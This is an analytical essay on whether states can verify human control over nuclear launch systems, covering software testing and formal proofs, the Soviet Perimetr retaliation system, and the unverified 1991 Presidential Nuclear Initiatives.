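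This method worked for three reasons. The inspectors used an instrument built by their own side, so they did not depend on a Soviet display. The host could not switch off the neutrons. Most importantly, the inspectors could measure a property that distinguished the forbidden missile from the permitted one without opening the canister. To cheat, the Soviet Union would have had to shield warheads inside the canister or rebuild the missile, either of which is much harder than editing a file.

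In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use the same example to argue that arms control has depended on physical measurements that experts can check independently. They find no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Ordinary programs present the same problem. A launch computer that waits for an officer may differ by a single instruction from one that does not, and no instrument outside the casing will detect the difference.

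### How far testing can go

Inspectors who cannot trust what they read in a program could run it and see what it does. Suppose the host lets them feed any combination of inputs into its launch-control program while they watch for a launch order that no person has authorised. If every input is a yes or a no, each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Forty inputs have 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 13 days.

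Eighty yes-or-no inputs have 2^80 combinations, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 38 billion years. A million test machines would still need 38,000 years. Eighty is also a small number of inputs for a real system. Ten typed characters typically take up that many bits of memory, and a radar report that gives a position as three ordinary 32-bit numbers contains 96. The calculation also assumes that the program responds only to its current inputs. A program that has a clock or keeps a record of past messages might pass every test this week and behave differently on a chosen date.

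Inspectors could test a random sample instead, which works well for finding honest mistakes. If a fault affects one input combination in a thousand, 3,000 random tests have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Random tests can easily miss a deliberate trap, because its designer can choose how rare to make it. If a single combination of 80 inputs opens the automatic route, a trillion random tests have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting it. Trained models can also behave in ways that tests miss.

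Nuclear command systems are hard to test even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Wick, a computer scientist at the software company Galois, observes in *Formal Methods for NC3* (2020) that these systems run less often than commercial ones, and that operators would need them most in damaged and unpredictable conditions. Engineers therefore have less experience of how the systems behave and more situations to test.

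### What a mathematical proof can add

A formal proof avoids the counting problem by reasoning about all possible inputs at once. Take a program with 80 on/off inputs, two of which record whether two officers have turned their keys. Suppose only one instruction sends a launch order, and the program reaches it only when both key inputs are on. Then the program never sends an order unless both are on, whatever the other 78 inputs are. This argument covers all 2^80 combinations without testing any of them. Real proofs are much longer, and engineers use software to construct and check them, but they work the same way.

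Wick describes one proof that the design has the desired properties and another that the code implements the design correctly. Tools for proofs about designs have existed for decades, while those for code are more recent. Galois used them with Amazon to verify components of Amazon's cloud storage service, and the engineers repeat the proofs whenever they modify the software. The guarantee depends on assumptions, including that the model of the hardware is accurate and that nobody has tampered with the software. To reduce these assumptions, Wick would ideally verify every layer: the hardware, the start-up process, the core of the operating system, the drivers and the application. In 2020 he thought this was beyond most projects, although researchers had made progress on each layer.

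Even a complete proof would have to describe human control in terms that a computer can detect. A program receives an electrical signal when an officer turns a key, and a relay wired to the switch could produce the same signal. The proof can therefore show that no order goes out without the two signals, but not that people sent them. It also applies only to the program that the engineers examined, so it cannot rule out a substituted copy or a second route for sending orders.

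The main obstacle to verification between rivals is access. Wick asks the designers for a description of the system's goals and an executable specification, a precise, machine-readable account of how the system is supposed to work. An outsider needs the specification to know what a proof establishes, and the code to know that the proof applies to the program. For a launch system, these documents would show which messages count as valid orders and what happens when links fail, information an enemy would want. A state could keep them secret and announce that it had a proof, but this would be another declaration that other governments couldn't check. A device that revealed only whether the proof is valid might help, if both sides could trust it.

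Shared specifications are more realistic for equipment that rivals build together. Wick offers his advice partly to the designers of CATALINK, a proposed system for leaders to communicate in a nuclear crisis. He points out that a machine-readable specification avoids translation errors. Both sides would want to read that specification. For launch systems, formal proof is probably most useful to the state that owns them, as a way to find its own mistakes.

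### The trade-off between transparency and security

The reluctance to share specifications is an example of a wider problem, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) use to explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarises their argument. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a later war. The two can agree only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and still safe for the host. The problem is worst where satellites and other outside monitoring are insufficient, and where inspectors would have to enter places that mix forbidden and permitted activity.

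A complete map of the connections to a nuclear command system's launch equipment would be good evidence that no automated path exists, but an attacker could use the same map to choose which cables to cut and which transmitters to jam. According to Blair, Russia had built Perimetr in case a first strike killed its leaders. A government with that fear has a strong reason to keep its communication routes secret, even if every one of them ends with a human being.

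The detargeting agreement is weaker evidence for this theory than it may seem. Inspectors would have had to examine computers that held war plans, and Coe and Vaynman would expect a state to refuse that kind of access. But the talks do not seem to have got as far as a refusal. Perhaps both governments knew the other would refuse and did not ask. They may equally have thought that the promise mattered too little to be worth checking, since it neither gave either side a military advantage nor took one away.

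Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) consider why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In Daley's summary, two properties matter: how easily an observer can distinguish a forbidden use from a permitted one, and how deeply the technology is integrated with legitimate activities. Missile silos are large and fixed, and their purpose is obvious, so inspectors in a silo field learn a lot about compliance and little about anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Inspectors in a biotechnology plant may therefore learn little about compliance and a lot about unrelated activities.

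Command software scores poorly on distinguishability because the permitted and forbidden versions can run on the same computer. How closely it is integrated with other uses varies. The circuits that fire a missile do little else, while the warning and communications networks also serve conventional forces. This is another reason to expect that a limit on launch equipment would be easier to inspect than one on warning or analysis. The comparison with Daley's examples isn't exact, because they concern civilian industry and a missile launch centre has no civilian use. Physical properties also don't fully determine whether governments can agree on inspections. Negotiations over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because governments disagreed about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

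Better technology could ease the trade-off by letting inspectors confirm compliance while seeing less, as some analysts hope, but it could also make the trade-off worse. Daley, who writes about monitoring the training of large AI models rather than nuclear command, argues that better analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data, including data an inspector stored years earlier. A host that expects this will offer less access, and the other side, being less certain, will ask for more. He proposes a requirement he calls filterability, under which the host could check what inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. It would be especially hard in a command system, where the same wiring diagram can be both the evidence of compliance and the secret.

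How much doubt a government should accept is also a political question. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year for a ban on nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven, though neither number came from seismologists. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the project would leave.

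Critics of an AI agreement could use the weaknesses of software inspection in the same way. A state could doctor a compiler, fake a display or hide a second route. But it would still need engineers to build the forbidden system, officers to test it, and all of them to keep quiet. The best way to judge an inspection scheme is by how many of these steps would have to succeed together. That will usually give a more encouraging picture than a list of every conceivable trick, though the risk will never be zero.

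In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, Podvig (2006) questions whether this kind of safety needs verification. Missiles that cannot launch at short notice cannot go off by accident, whether or not a rival can see that they are disabled. Visible measures could make a crisis worse, because each side would watch for the other to restore its missiles and might race to restore its own first. Podvig proposes that both countries keep their forces off alert most of the time without revealing when. Detargeting does not meet his standard, because commanders could reverse it in real time if they believed a warning.

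His argument applies well to a state that keeps machines out of its launch path, since that state avoids the risk of a faulty machine even if nobody believes it has done so. The argument applies less well to the rival, which has to base its plans on what it suspects. A government that wrongly believes the other side has an automatic launch system may decide that it needs one too.

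## Perimetr and the chance of finding a hidden automatic system

In the 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimetr, a back-up system that could order a nuclear counter-attack after an American strike had killed the country's leaders. Many people call it the Dead Hand, which suggests a machine that could launch missiles by itself, but some of those who worked on it insist that a person had to take the last step. American intelligence tracked a test of the system in 1984. The public learned of the system from insiders in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Perimetr is one of the closest cases to a test of whether one state can detect another's automated launch path without its help.

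The journalist David Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards feared "decapitation", an American missile strike that would kill them within minutes. American presidents had a similar fear and gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. According to Blair (2014), Soviet political culture ruled out such delegation because it depended on control from the top. Soviet leaders instead had deep command bunkers dug and looked for ways to automate retaliation.

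### From activation to launch

Perimetr stays off in peacetime, and the leadership would activate it in a crisis. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a "preliminary command" that connects the communication links, which in peacetime cannot physically carry a launch order, and authorises a reserve command post to issue that order under certain conditions. Since the preliminary command launches nothing, leaders might give it fairly early. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article based on interviews with the system's designers and operators, adds that the General Staff would send part of the missiles' unlocking codes to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, which could then function without further instructions.

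Sensors would then monitor ground shock, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes the system's logic as a chain of conditions. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped build the system.

1. If a senior official has switched the system on, it checks the sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
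2. If the sensors indicate one, the system tests its links to the General Staff's war room.
3. If a link still works and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone in authority is alive to give orders.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep, protected bunker.

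An earthquake could shake the ground and cut the cables, but the lack of radiation should distinguish it from a nuclear attack. A single accidental nuclear explosion near the war room would be harder to rule out, because it could trigger the sensors and break the links at the same time.

If the bunker sends the order, rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads lift off from hardened silos. They broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. Missiles in silos can respond without any action by their own crews.

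### What the people in the bunker do

The main accounts agree on most of this sequence, including the advance activation, the sensors, the loss of communications and the rockets, but they differ on the role of the people in the bunker. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is "totally automated", so the team is necessary but does not appear to decide anything. Blair's later wording varied. He told Congress in 1997 that the system was for "quasi-automatic" retaliation, and by 2007 he was calling it "semi-automatic", but in 2014 he again wrote of an apparatus that "automated retaliation".

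Yarynich said the crew had a real choice. He told Thompson that if there were explosions and all communications had failed, the people in the facility "can" launch, and he asked Thompson to underline the word. He also said that before 1985 Soviet engineers had designed several systems that needed no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all. Thompson doubted that the choice would mean much to a soldier alone underground, with a checklist in front of him and every sign that his country had been destroyed. When asked what he would do himself, Yarynich said he did not know.

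Hoffman uses the name Dead Hand for the automatic design. In a radio interview, he said the Soviet Union instead chose a system in which three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker would have had to decide whether to launch the command rockets. In his 2025 paper, Podvig similarly concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but he is more cautious and calls the operators' degree of autonomy "unknown".

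Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of automation. Perimetr automated the delivery of a launch order, so a missile could leave its silo without action by its local crew, while a Dead Hand would also automate the decision to send the order. Podvig criticized Blair for this confusion in replies to readers of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), saying that Perimetr "did not and does not" have an automatic response.

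Soviet designers worked on automatic versions of Perimetr. In one plan, leaders would have activated the system in advance, and the command rockets would have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a certain time. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project reports that the planners rejected this because they might be unable to stop the countdown, and that by all indications nobody deployed it. The other design used sensors as the trigger, and the evidence on it is contradictory.

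Much of that evidence comes from interviews that John Hines and his colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, conducted with former Soviet officials. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a December 1992 conversation with General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He said that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles after light, radiation and pressure sensors triggered it, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin answered that the system was switched off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

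Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But he said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, evidently while chief of the General Staff, had rejected it, and nobody built it. Hines and colleagues report that, according to Surikov, Akhromeyev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the system existed. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviet Union had stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. However, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several other interviewees said the trigger was deployed for use in crises. The records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are based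 on the interviewers' notes rather than tapes, so they could omit a qualification about the crew.

A document from the time, published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, is more persuasive than any of these memories. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Belyakov was writing for his own side, and he would hardly have asked for a system the country already had. The leadership could have changed its mind later, but Podvig says that the Soviet documents show too little support for the idea among the leadership, and that the command system never operated this way.

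Perimetr most likely required a person in the bunker to decide whether to give the launch order, so it was not an automated launch path. On Blair's 1993 reading, the crew only carried out a procedure, which would make the system automated. The sensors, bunker and rockets could be the same in both cases, and only the crew's instructions and training would differ.

### How long the secret lasted

Engineers flew the command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, and six flights succeeded fully and one partially. The system entered service in January 1985, before the tests ended.

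| Date | Event | Time from entry into service |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Flight tests of the command rocket begin | About 6 years before |
| November 1984 | Soviet forces rehearse the whole sequence | 2 months before |
| December 1992 | Korobushin describes an automatic system to Hines | Almost 8 years |
| October 1993 | Blair describes Perimetr in the *New York Times* | 8 years 9 months |
| 2003 | Yarynich publishes a book on nuclear command systems | About 18 years |
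| September 2009 | The interviews become public, and Thompson's article appears | 24 years 8 months |
| 2011 | The commander of Russia's missile forces confirms that Perimetr is operational | About 26 years |

About 14 years passed between the first flight tests and Blair's article. The system was in service for almost seven years before the Soviet Union dissolved, and no public description of it from that period has come to light. The Hines interviews appear in a report that BDM finished for the Pentagon in September 1995. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, first published the report in September 2009, the same year as Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, so the interviews were new evidence for most readers then.

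More information followed Blair's article, but it came from a small group of people. According to the notes to the 2001 Russian Nuclear Forces Project chapter, almost no information about the Russian command system exists, and works by Blair and Yarynich are among the few sources. Podvig's 2025 account repeatedly cites Yarynich's 2003 book. Agreement between these authors is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had found the facts independently.

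### What the 1984 test revealed from outside

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the test seemed unremarkable, but Soviet officers had started it by sending an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station then ordered the launch of a command rocket, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. As it flew, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka.

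American satellites and radars could observe both launches, their timing and their trajectories. If the Americans also recorded the radio broadcast, they had a reasonable chance of working out that the first missile had fired the second. The United States had built its own command rockets, so the idea was familiar. But the same two launches would have followed whether a machine or an officer had triggered the first missile.

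An example with invented numbers shows how little such an observation contributes. An analyst who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side has an automatic trigger should keep that estimate after seeing the test's tracking data, because the data would look the same with or without one. Then a general tells her that the trigger exists. If he would say so 60 per cent of the time when the trigger exists and 10 per cent of the time when it does not, her estimate should rise to 60 per cent. Later an engineer tells her that nobody built it. If he would say that 30 per cent of the time when the trigger exists and 90 per cent of the time when it does not, her estimate should fall to 33 per cent.

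Perimetr's rockets were visible from outside, but the West learned its decision rule from people like Yarynich and Korobushin, who talked to Americans after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had sworn them to secrecy. Some of them were afraid even then. Yarynich was still looking over his shoulder when he met Thompson in a Washington restaurant in 2009.

Governments may have known about Perimetr before it became public. Blair writes that American officials corroborated key details, so some of them had relevant information by October 1993 and may have had it for years. But George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, responded to the news in 2009 by saying he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". Neither answer is conclusive, because officials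 with security clearances may have reason to feign ignorance and Shultz may have forgotten. If analysts did understand Perimetr in the 1980s, their knowledge either never reached the secretary of state or stayed secret. Secret knowledge could have helped Washington to plan, but it could not have supported a public charge that Moscow had broken a promise.

One case proves little. Researchers can study Perimetr because people eventually talked about it. As with cheating on treaties, the record is missing any systems that were never discovered or that an intelligence agency found and never mentioned, so the case cannot provide a detection rate. It does show that a large programme, with rockets, bunkers and years of flight tests, could stay out of public view for more than a decade. A modern automatic system might need much less new equipment, because it could use existing networks and software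 that leaves no outward signature. But intelligence agencies can now try to break into those networks, an option that hardly existed in 1984.

False accusations deserve as much attention as missed violations. The Soviet Union probably did not have a fully automatic system, so the West probably did not miss a violation that current pledges would forbid. But a government that relied on Korobushin's testimony or Blair's first article would have accused Moscow of having one. Three decades of interviews, memoirs and documents have made that charge look doubtful without disproving it. Burr and Savranskaya report a similar mistake on a larger scale. The BDM study concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness, partly because they had counted the missiles but did not realise how far the arms industry, rather than the high command, was driving the growth of the arsenal.

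### Why a deterrent stayed secret

A system that guarantees retaliation should discourage an attack only if the attacker knows about it, a point made in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 satire *Dr. Strangelove*. For this reason, the United States told the Soviet Union about Looking Glass, the command aircraft that it kept in the air from 1961 to 1990 so that someone could always give the launch order. The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimetr. According to Thompson, the Soviet military did not even tell its own arms negotiators.

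Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimetr was mainly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, planners in Moscow expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader with an ambiguous warning could switch on Perimetr and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch at once. For this purpose, only the Soviet leadership needed to know that the system existed, and secrecy made it harder for the Americans to find a way to disable it.

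The explanation comes from a man who helped to build Perimetr and was proud of it, which is a reason for some scepticism. But it fits Podvig's wider account, in which Soviet planners preferred to wait for explosions on their own territory before they retaliated. It also fits what happened to Belyakov's proposal for an automatic system with "a notification to the adversary", presumably meant to discourage a decapitating strike. The leadership adopted neither the system nor the notification.

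If this is right, a state's silence is poor evidence that it has no fully automatic deterrent. Soviet leaders had practical reasons to hide Perimetr, even though knowledge of it might have deterred an attack. Yarynich came to favour publicity, and in 2009 he argued that Russia was running a greater risk in future crises by refusing to talk about the system.

### Perimetr since the Cold War

Russia kept Perimetr after 1991. In 2003 Blair wrote that radio posts near Moscow had become vulnerable and that a bunker under Kosvinsky mountain, in the Urals, had restored the military's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Sergei Karakaev, the commander who in 2024 called replacing human decision-makers "currently impractical", gave the official confirmation in 2011. In November 2018 the Interfax news agency reported that Russia had modernised the system. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive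 and Modernized?* translates the Interfax story, which was about an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired missile forces general. Yesin warned that Perimetr might lose its effectiveness if American intermediate-range missiles returned to Europe.

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand as a public threat during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark contained no technical information, and it was forceful partly because it is unclear what the system can do.

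Little else is known about its present design. Podvig thinks the basic procedures are probably still the Soviet ones, though he accepts some may have changed. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any explosion. This may be a real change in planning or an attempt to keep an attacker guessing. Russia's 2026 pledge of a "decisive role" for human judgement does not establish how much freedom the duty crew has.

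## The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives and restraint without verification

Between September 1991 and January 1992, while Perimetr was still a secret, the American, Soviet and Russian presidents announced that they would pull back thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. These promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, included no inspections. *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, a reference page from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes them as "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that nobody could verify. It credits them with taking perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date.

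### The announcements

Short-range nuclear weapons, also called tactical or nonstrategic weapons, include artillery shells, mines, naval depth charges and bombs for fighter aircraft. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had spread them widely among their armies and fleets.

George H. W. Bush announced the first initiatives on 27 September 1991. He ordered the military to bring home and destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. The navy would take its tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, destroy many of them and store the rest in case of a crisis. Bush kept nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. He also took all strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and halted several missile programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). The United States would do all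 this whatever the Soviet Union did. Susan Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that reciprocity was a condition only for his proposals for talks and for a formal agreement on long-range missiles, which became the START II treaty.

Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev's Nuclear-Reduction Plan* lists his unilateral steps, which included eliminating nuclear artillery and the warheads of tactical rockets. He would remove tactical weapons from ships and multipurpose submarines, move nuclear air-defence missiles to central bases, and take heavy bombers and 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. He also offered to destroy all naval tactical weapons and to move the bombs for tactical aircraft into central storage if the United States did the same, but Washington accepted neither offer.

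By January 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush announced further cuts in American weapons programmes. He also offered to make larger cuts if the former Soviet republics dismantled all their land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The United States would then dismantle its own and cut its submarine-launched force by a third, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Would Cut Warheads by Half if Ex-Soviets Do So* (1992) reported. The next day Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed Gorbachev's promises on behalf of Russia and specified, for some of them, what fraction of the weapons would be eliminated.

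| Weapons | American promise | Soviet and Russian promise | Soviet deadline for destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | 2000 |
| Nuclear mines | None | Destroy all | 1998 |
| Air-defence warheads | None | Withdraw to storage, destroy half | 1996 |
| Naval tactical weapons | Withdraw from the fleet, destroy many | Withdraw from the fleet, destroy a third | 1995 |
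| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Destroy half | Not stated |

The deadlines come from a late 1991 Soviet document published by the National Security Archive. Its drafters expected to remove the weapons from the fleet in eight or nine months but allowed up to nine years to complete the promised destruction. Most of the destruction would therefore take place long after the weapons had left their units, under governments that had not made the promise.

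### Why neither side asked for inspectors

Treaties took too long to negotiate. The START talks began in 1982 and produced a treaty only in July 1991. Bush's officials prepared his speech within weeks and told almost nobody. Koch writes that Gorbachev and the closest American allies learned of it only hours beforehand, and only at the most senior level. Negotiating over inspectors would have involved the ministries and military staffs that this procedure was meant to avoid.

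Much of the hurry came from events in Moscow in August 1991, when a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev and he lost control of his nuclear briefcase for a time. Koch lists worry about Soviet command and control among the American motives. Short-range weapons were the most troubling because they were small enough to steal and were kept in several republics that were about to become independent. An inspection agreement would normally have started with a list of storage sites. Drawing up and exchanging that list would have taken time, and thieves could have used a leaked copy to find the weapons.

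Nobody had a good way to count tactical nuclear weapons. START counted missiles, silos and bombers, which are large, and assigned a number of warheads to each. But a gun can fire both nuclear and ordinary shells, so counting guns reveals little about the number of nuclear shells. To count the shells, inspectors would have had to enter storage bunkers, and no treaty had yet allowed them to count stored warheads.

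Bush also expected to lose little if the Soviet Union did not follow. In his *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he said that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was "no longer a realistic threat". Stopping such an invasion had been the main purpose of the nuclear artillery in Europe. Gorbachev had his own reasons to answer quickly. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, which has published the CIA's paper on his offer, says the agency speculated that he wanted to reassert his leadership after the coup attempt.

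### The evidence that emerged anyway

On 6 October, the day after Gorbachev's announcement, American and Soviet delegations led by Reginald Bartholomew and Alexei Obukhov met from ten in the morning until seven in the evening. They met to exchange views on the practical side of the initiatives, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991). Talks like these let each side ask what the other meant, though neither had a right to check the answers.

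American intelligence could check some of Gorbachev's claims against the figures on long-range missiles that the two countries had exchanged for START in September 1990. The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* summarises an American assessment of 31 October 1991. Using the START figures, the analysts concluded that the 503 missiles Gorbachev was taking off alert included some that the Soviet military had already deactivated. They had no such figures for short-range weapons.

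The withdrawals left traces, because warheads travel in special railway cars under guard and the emptied storage sites no longer need troops and fences. Ships could in principle be checked too. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists measured radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, partly with a detector on a passing helicopter. Neither government turned this experiment into an inspection scheme.

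Bush reported in July 1992 that the United States had completed its withdrawals (Bush 1992, *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*). In March of that year, Ukrainian President Leonid Kravchuk had suspended transfers of tactical weapons to Russia because Ukraine had no assurance that Russia would destroy them. The transfers resumed after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the dismantlement, and the last of the weapons left Ukraine in May. Unlike Bush, Kravchuk could hold back the weapons until Russia responded.

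Threat reduction, an American programme to help secure and dismantle the former Soviet arsenal, added another source of information. Congress approved the first money in late 1991, and the Pentagon paid for safer railway cars, protective blankets and storage containers. American officials learned much about how Russia moved its warheads. But Russia did not let them watch it dismantle them, so they had far better evidence that the weapons had left the field than that Russia had destroyed them.

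### Whether Russia kept its promises

At the NPT review conference in 2000, Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov said that Russia had withdrawn its naval weapons and destroyed the promised shares of its naval, air-defence and air-delivered warheads. He said it had nearly finished destroying its nuclear artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not fulfilled all its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that Russia had carried out practically all the reductions, and that the initiatives were in any case gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon accused Russia of violating the initiatives, among other commitments.

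These statements are hard to settle because Yeltsin promised to destroy fractions of a stock that he never declared. Suppose outsiders estimated that Russia had between 2,000 and 4,000 weapons of one type in 1991, and Russia promised to destroy half. If they later estimate that 1,500 remain, Russia may have done more than it promised, or it may have fallen 500 short. A promise to destroy every weapon of a type is easier to judge, since one confirmed example after the deadline would show that Russia had not finished. The artillery shells and tactical missile warheads are therefore the best test of Russia's record, but even for these, judging compliance depends on secret intelligence about what bunkers contain.

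Outsiders still disagree about how many nonstrategic warheads Russia has. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that it had "up to 2,000 warheads" in this category, while the Federation of American Scientists estimated 1,477. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives both figures. Some of these warheads may belong to types that Russia promised only to reduce, so the total alone cannot show a breach.

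The State Department's annual compliance reports have become less informative about the initiatives. The 2023 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, still had a chapter on them, but it only referred readers to a separate report to the Senate. The contents pages of the 2024 and 2025 editions list no such chapter. Both editions have secret annexes, and the department may have put its findings elsewhere, so the omission does not show that Russia kept its pledges. A 2026 State Department report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found "no indications of a large-scale increase" in Russia's nonstrategic warheads. This is reassuring about recent growth, but it does not establish whether Russia ever finished the destruction it pledged.

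American findings deserve some caution too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the department for offering little evidence in its 2020 compliance report. The Trump administration was then leaving or questioning several arms control agreements and had a motive to emphasise Russian failures. Intelligence agencies may have had better evidence that they could not publish. Russia could have responded by inviting observers to its storage sites but did not, though the initiatives had never required it to.

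Russia probably carried out most of the withdrawals and much of the destruction, though it may have kept some weapons it had promised to destroy. Even so, the reductions were a large gain. A treaty that took as long to negotiate as START would have been completed in 2000, eight years after the last tactical weapons left Ukraine.

### When restraint enforces itself

The initiatives worked without inspectors because each government wanted to do most of what it promised. People often argue that governments would keep machines out of the launch decision without inspectors for the same reason, and a simple model shows what that argument requires.

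Suppose a government compares the military advantage it expects from an automated launch path, such as more certain retaliation after a surprise attack, with the expected harm from an accidental launch. The expected harm is the chance that the system launches by mistake multiplied by the damage, and both quantities are in the same invented units. The advantage may seem larger if the rival has automated too, because the rival then looks more dangerous. Let the advantage be 1 if the rival keeps humans in charge and 5 if it does not.

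- If the expected cost of an accident is 6, the government will refrain whatever it believes about the rival. It needs no verification.
- If the cost is 0.5, it will automate whatever it believes. A promise would hold only if the rival could detect a breach and make it expensive.
- If the cost is 3, its choice depends on its beliefs. With a probability *q* that the rival has automated, the expected advantage is 1 + 4*q*, which stays below 3 as long as *q* is less than one half.

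In the last case, even weak evidence can matter. A government that puts the chance of a hidden system at 60 per cent would automate, but it would decide against automating if evidence lowered its estimate to 40 per cent. The same evidence would not change its decision if the estimate fell from 95 per cent to 80.

In 1991 Bush had little use for his nuclear artillery shells and would have given them up regardless. Russia's conventional forces later weakened, and its officials came to describe nonstrategic weapons as an offset to the conventional superiority of the United States and NATO. As the weapons became more useful to Russia, it had less reason to destroy the rest. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) finds a similar pattern across 35 years of American assessments, with Moscow's compliance improving as the Cold War ended and deteriorating when competition returned. Ford was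 an assistant secretary of state defending his department's findings, so he is not a neutral judge, but the pattern is what one would expect when promises depend on the interests of the state that makes them.

Most governments would probably forgo an automated launch path out of self-interest. The exception is a government that fears a decapitation strike, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimetr. Better missiles or cyber weapons could make that fear more common. A pledge of human control that rests on self-interest is therefore least reliable in a severe crisis.

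### From warheads to software

The comparison with 1991 is weakest on physical evidence. Soviet forces needed trains, guards and months of work to bring their weapons home, and many soldiers took part. A small team could remove an automated launch path by disconnecting one cable or deleting one program, and few people could later describe what had happened.

Deleting a program would also be as quick to reverse as detargeting. By contrast, the 1992 withdrawal of Soviet tactical weapons from Belarus took about three decades to reverse, and the return of Russian weapons was conspicuous. American intelligence described how a storage site was renovated and Belarusian crews were trained, and the Belarusian president announced in 2024 that "several dozen" weapons had arrived.

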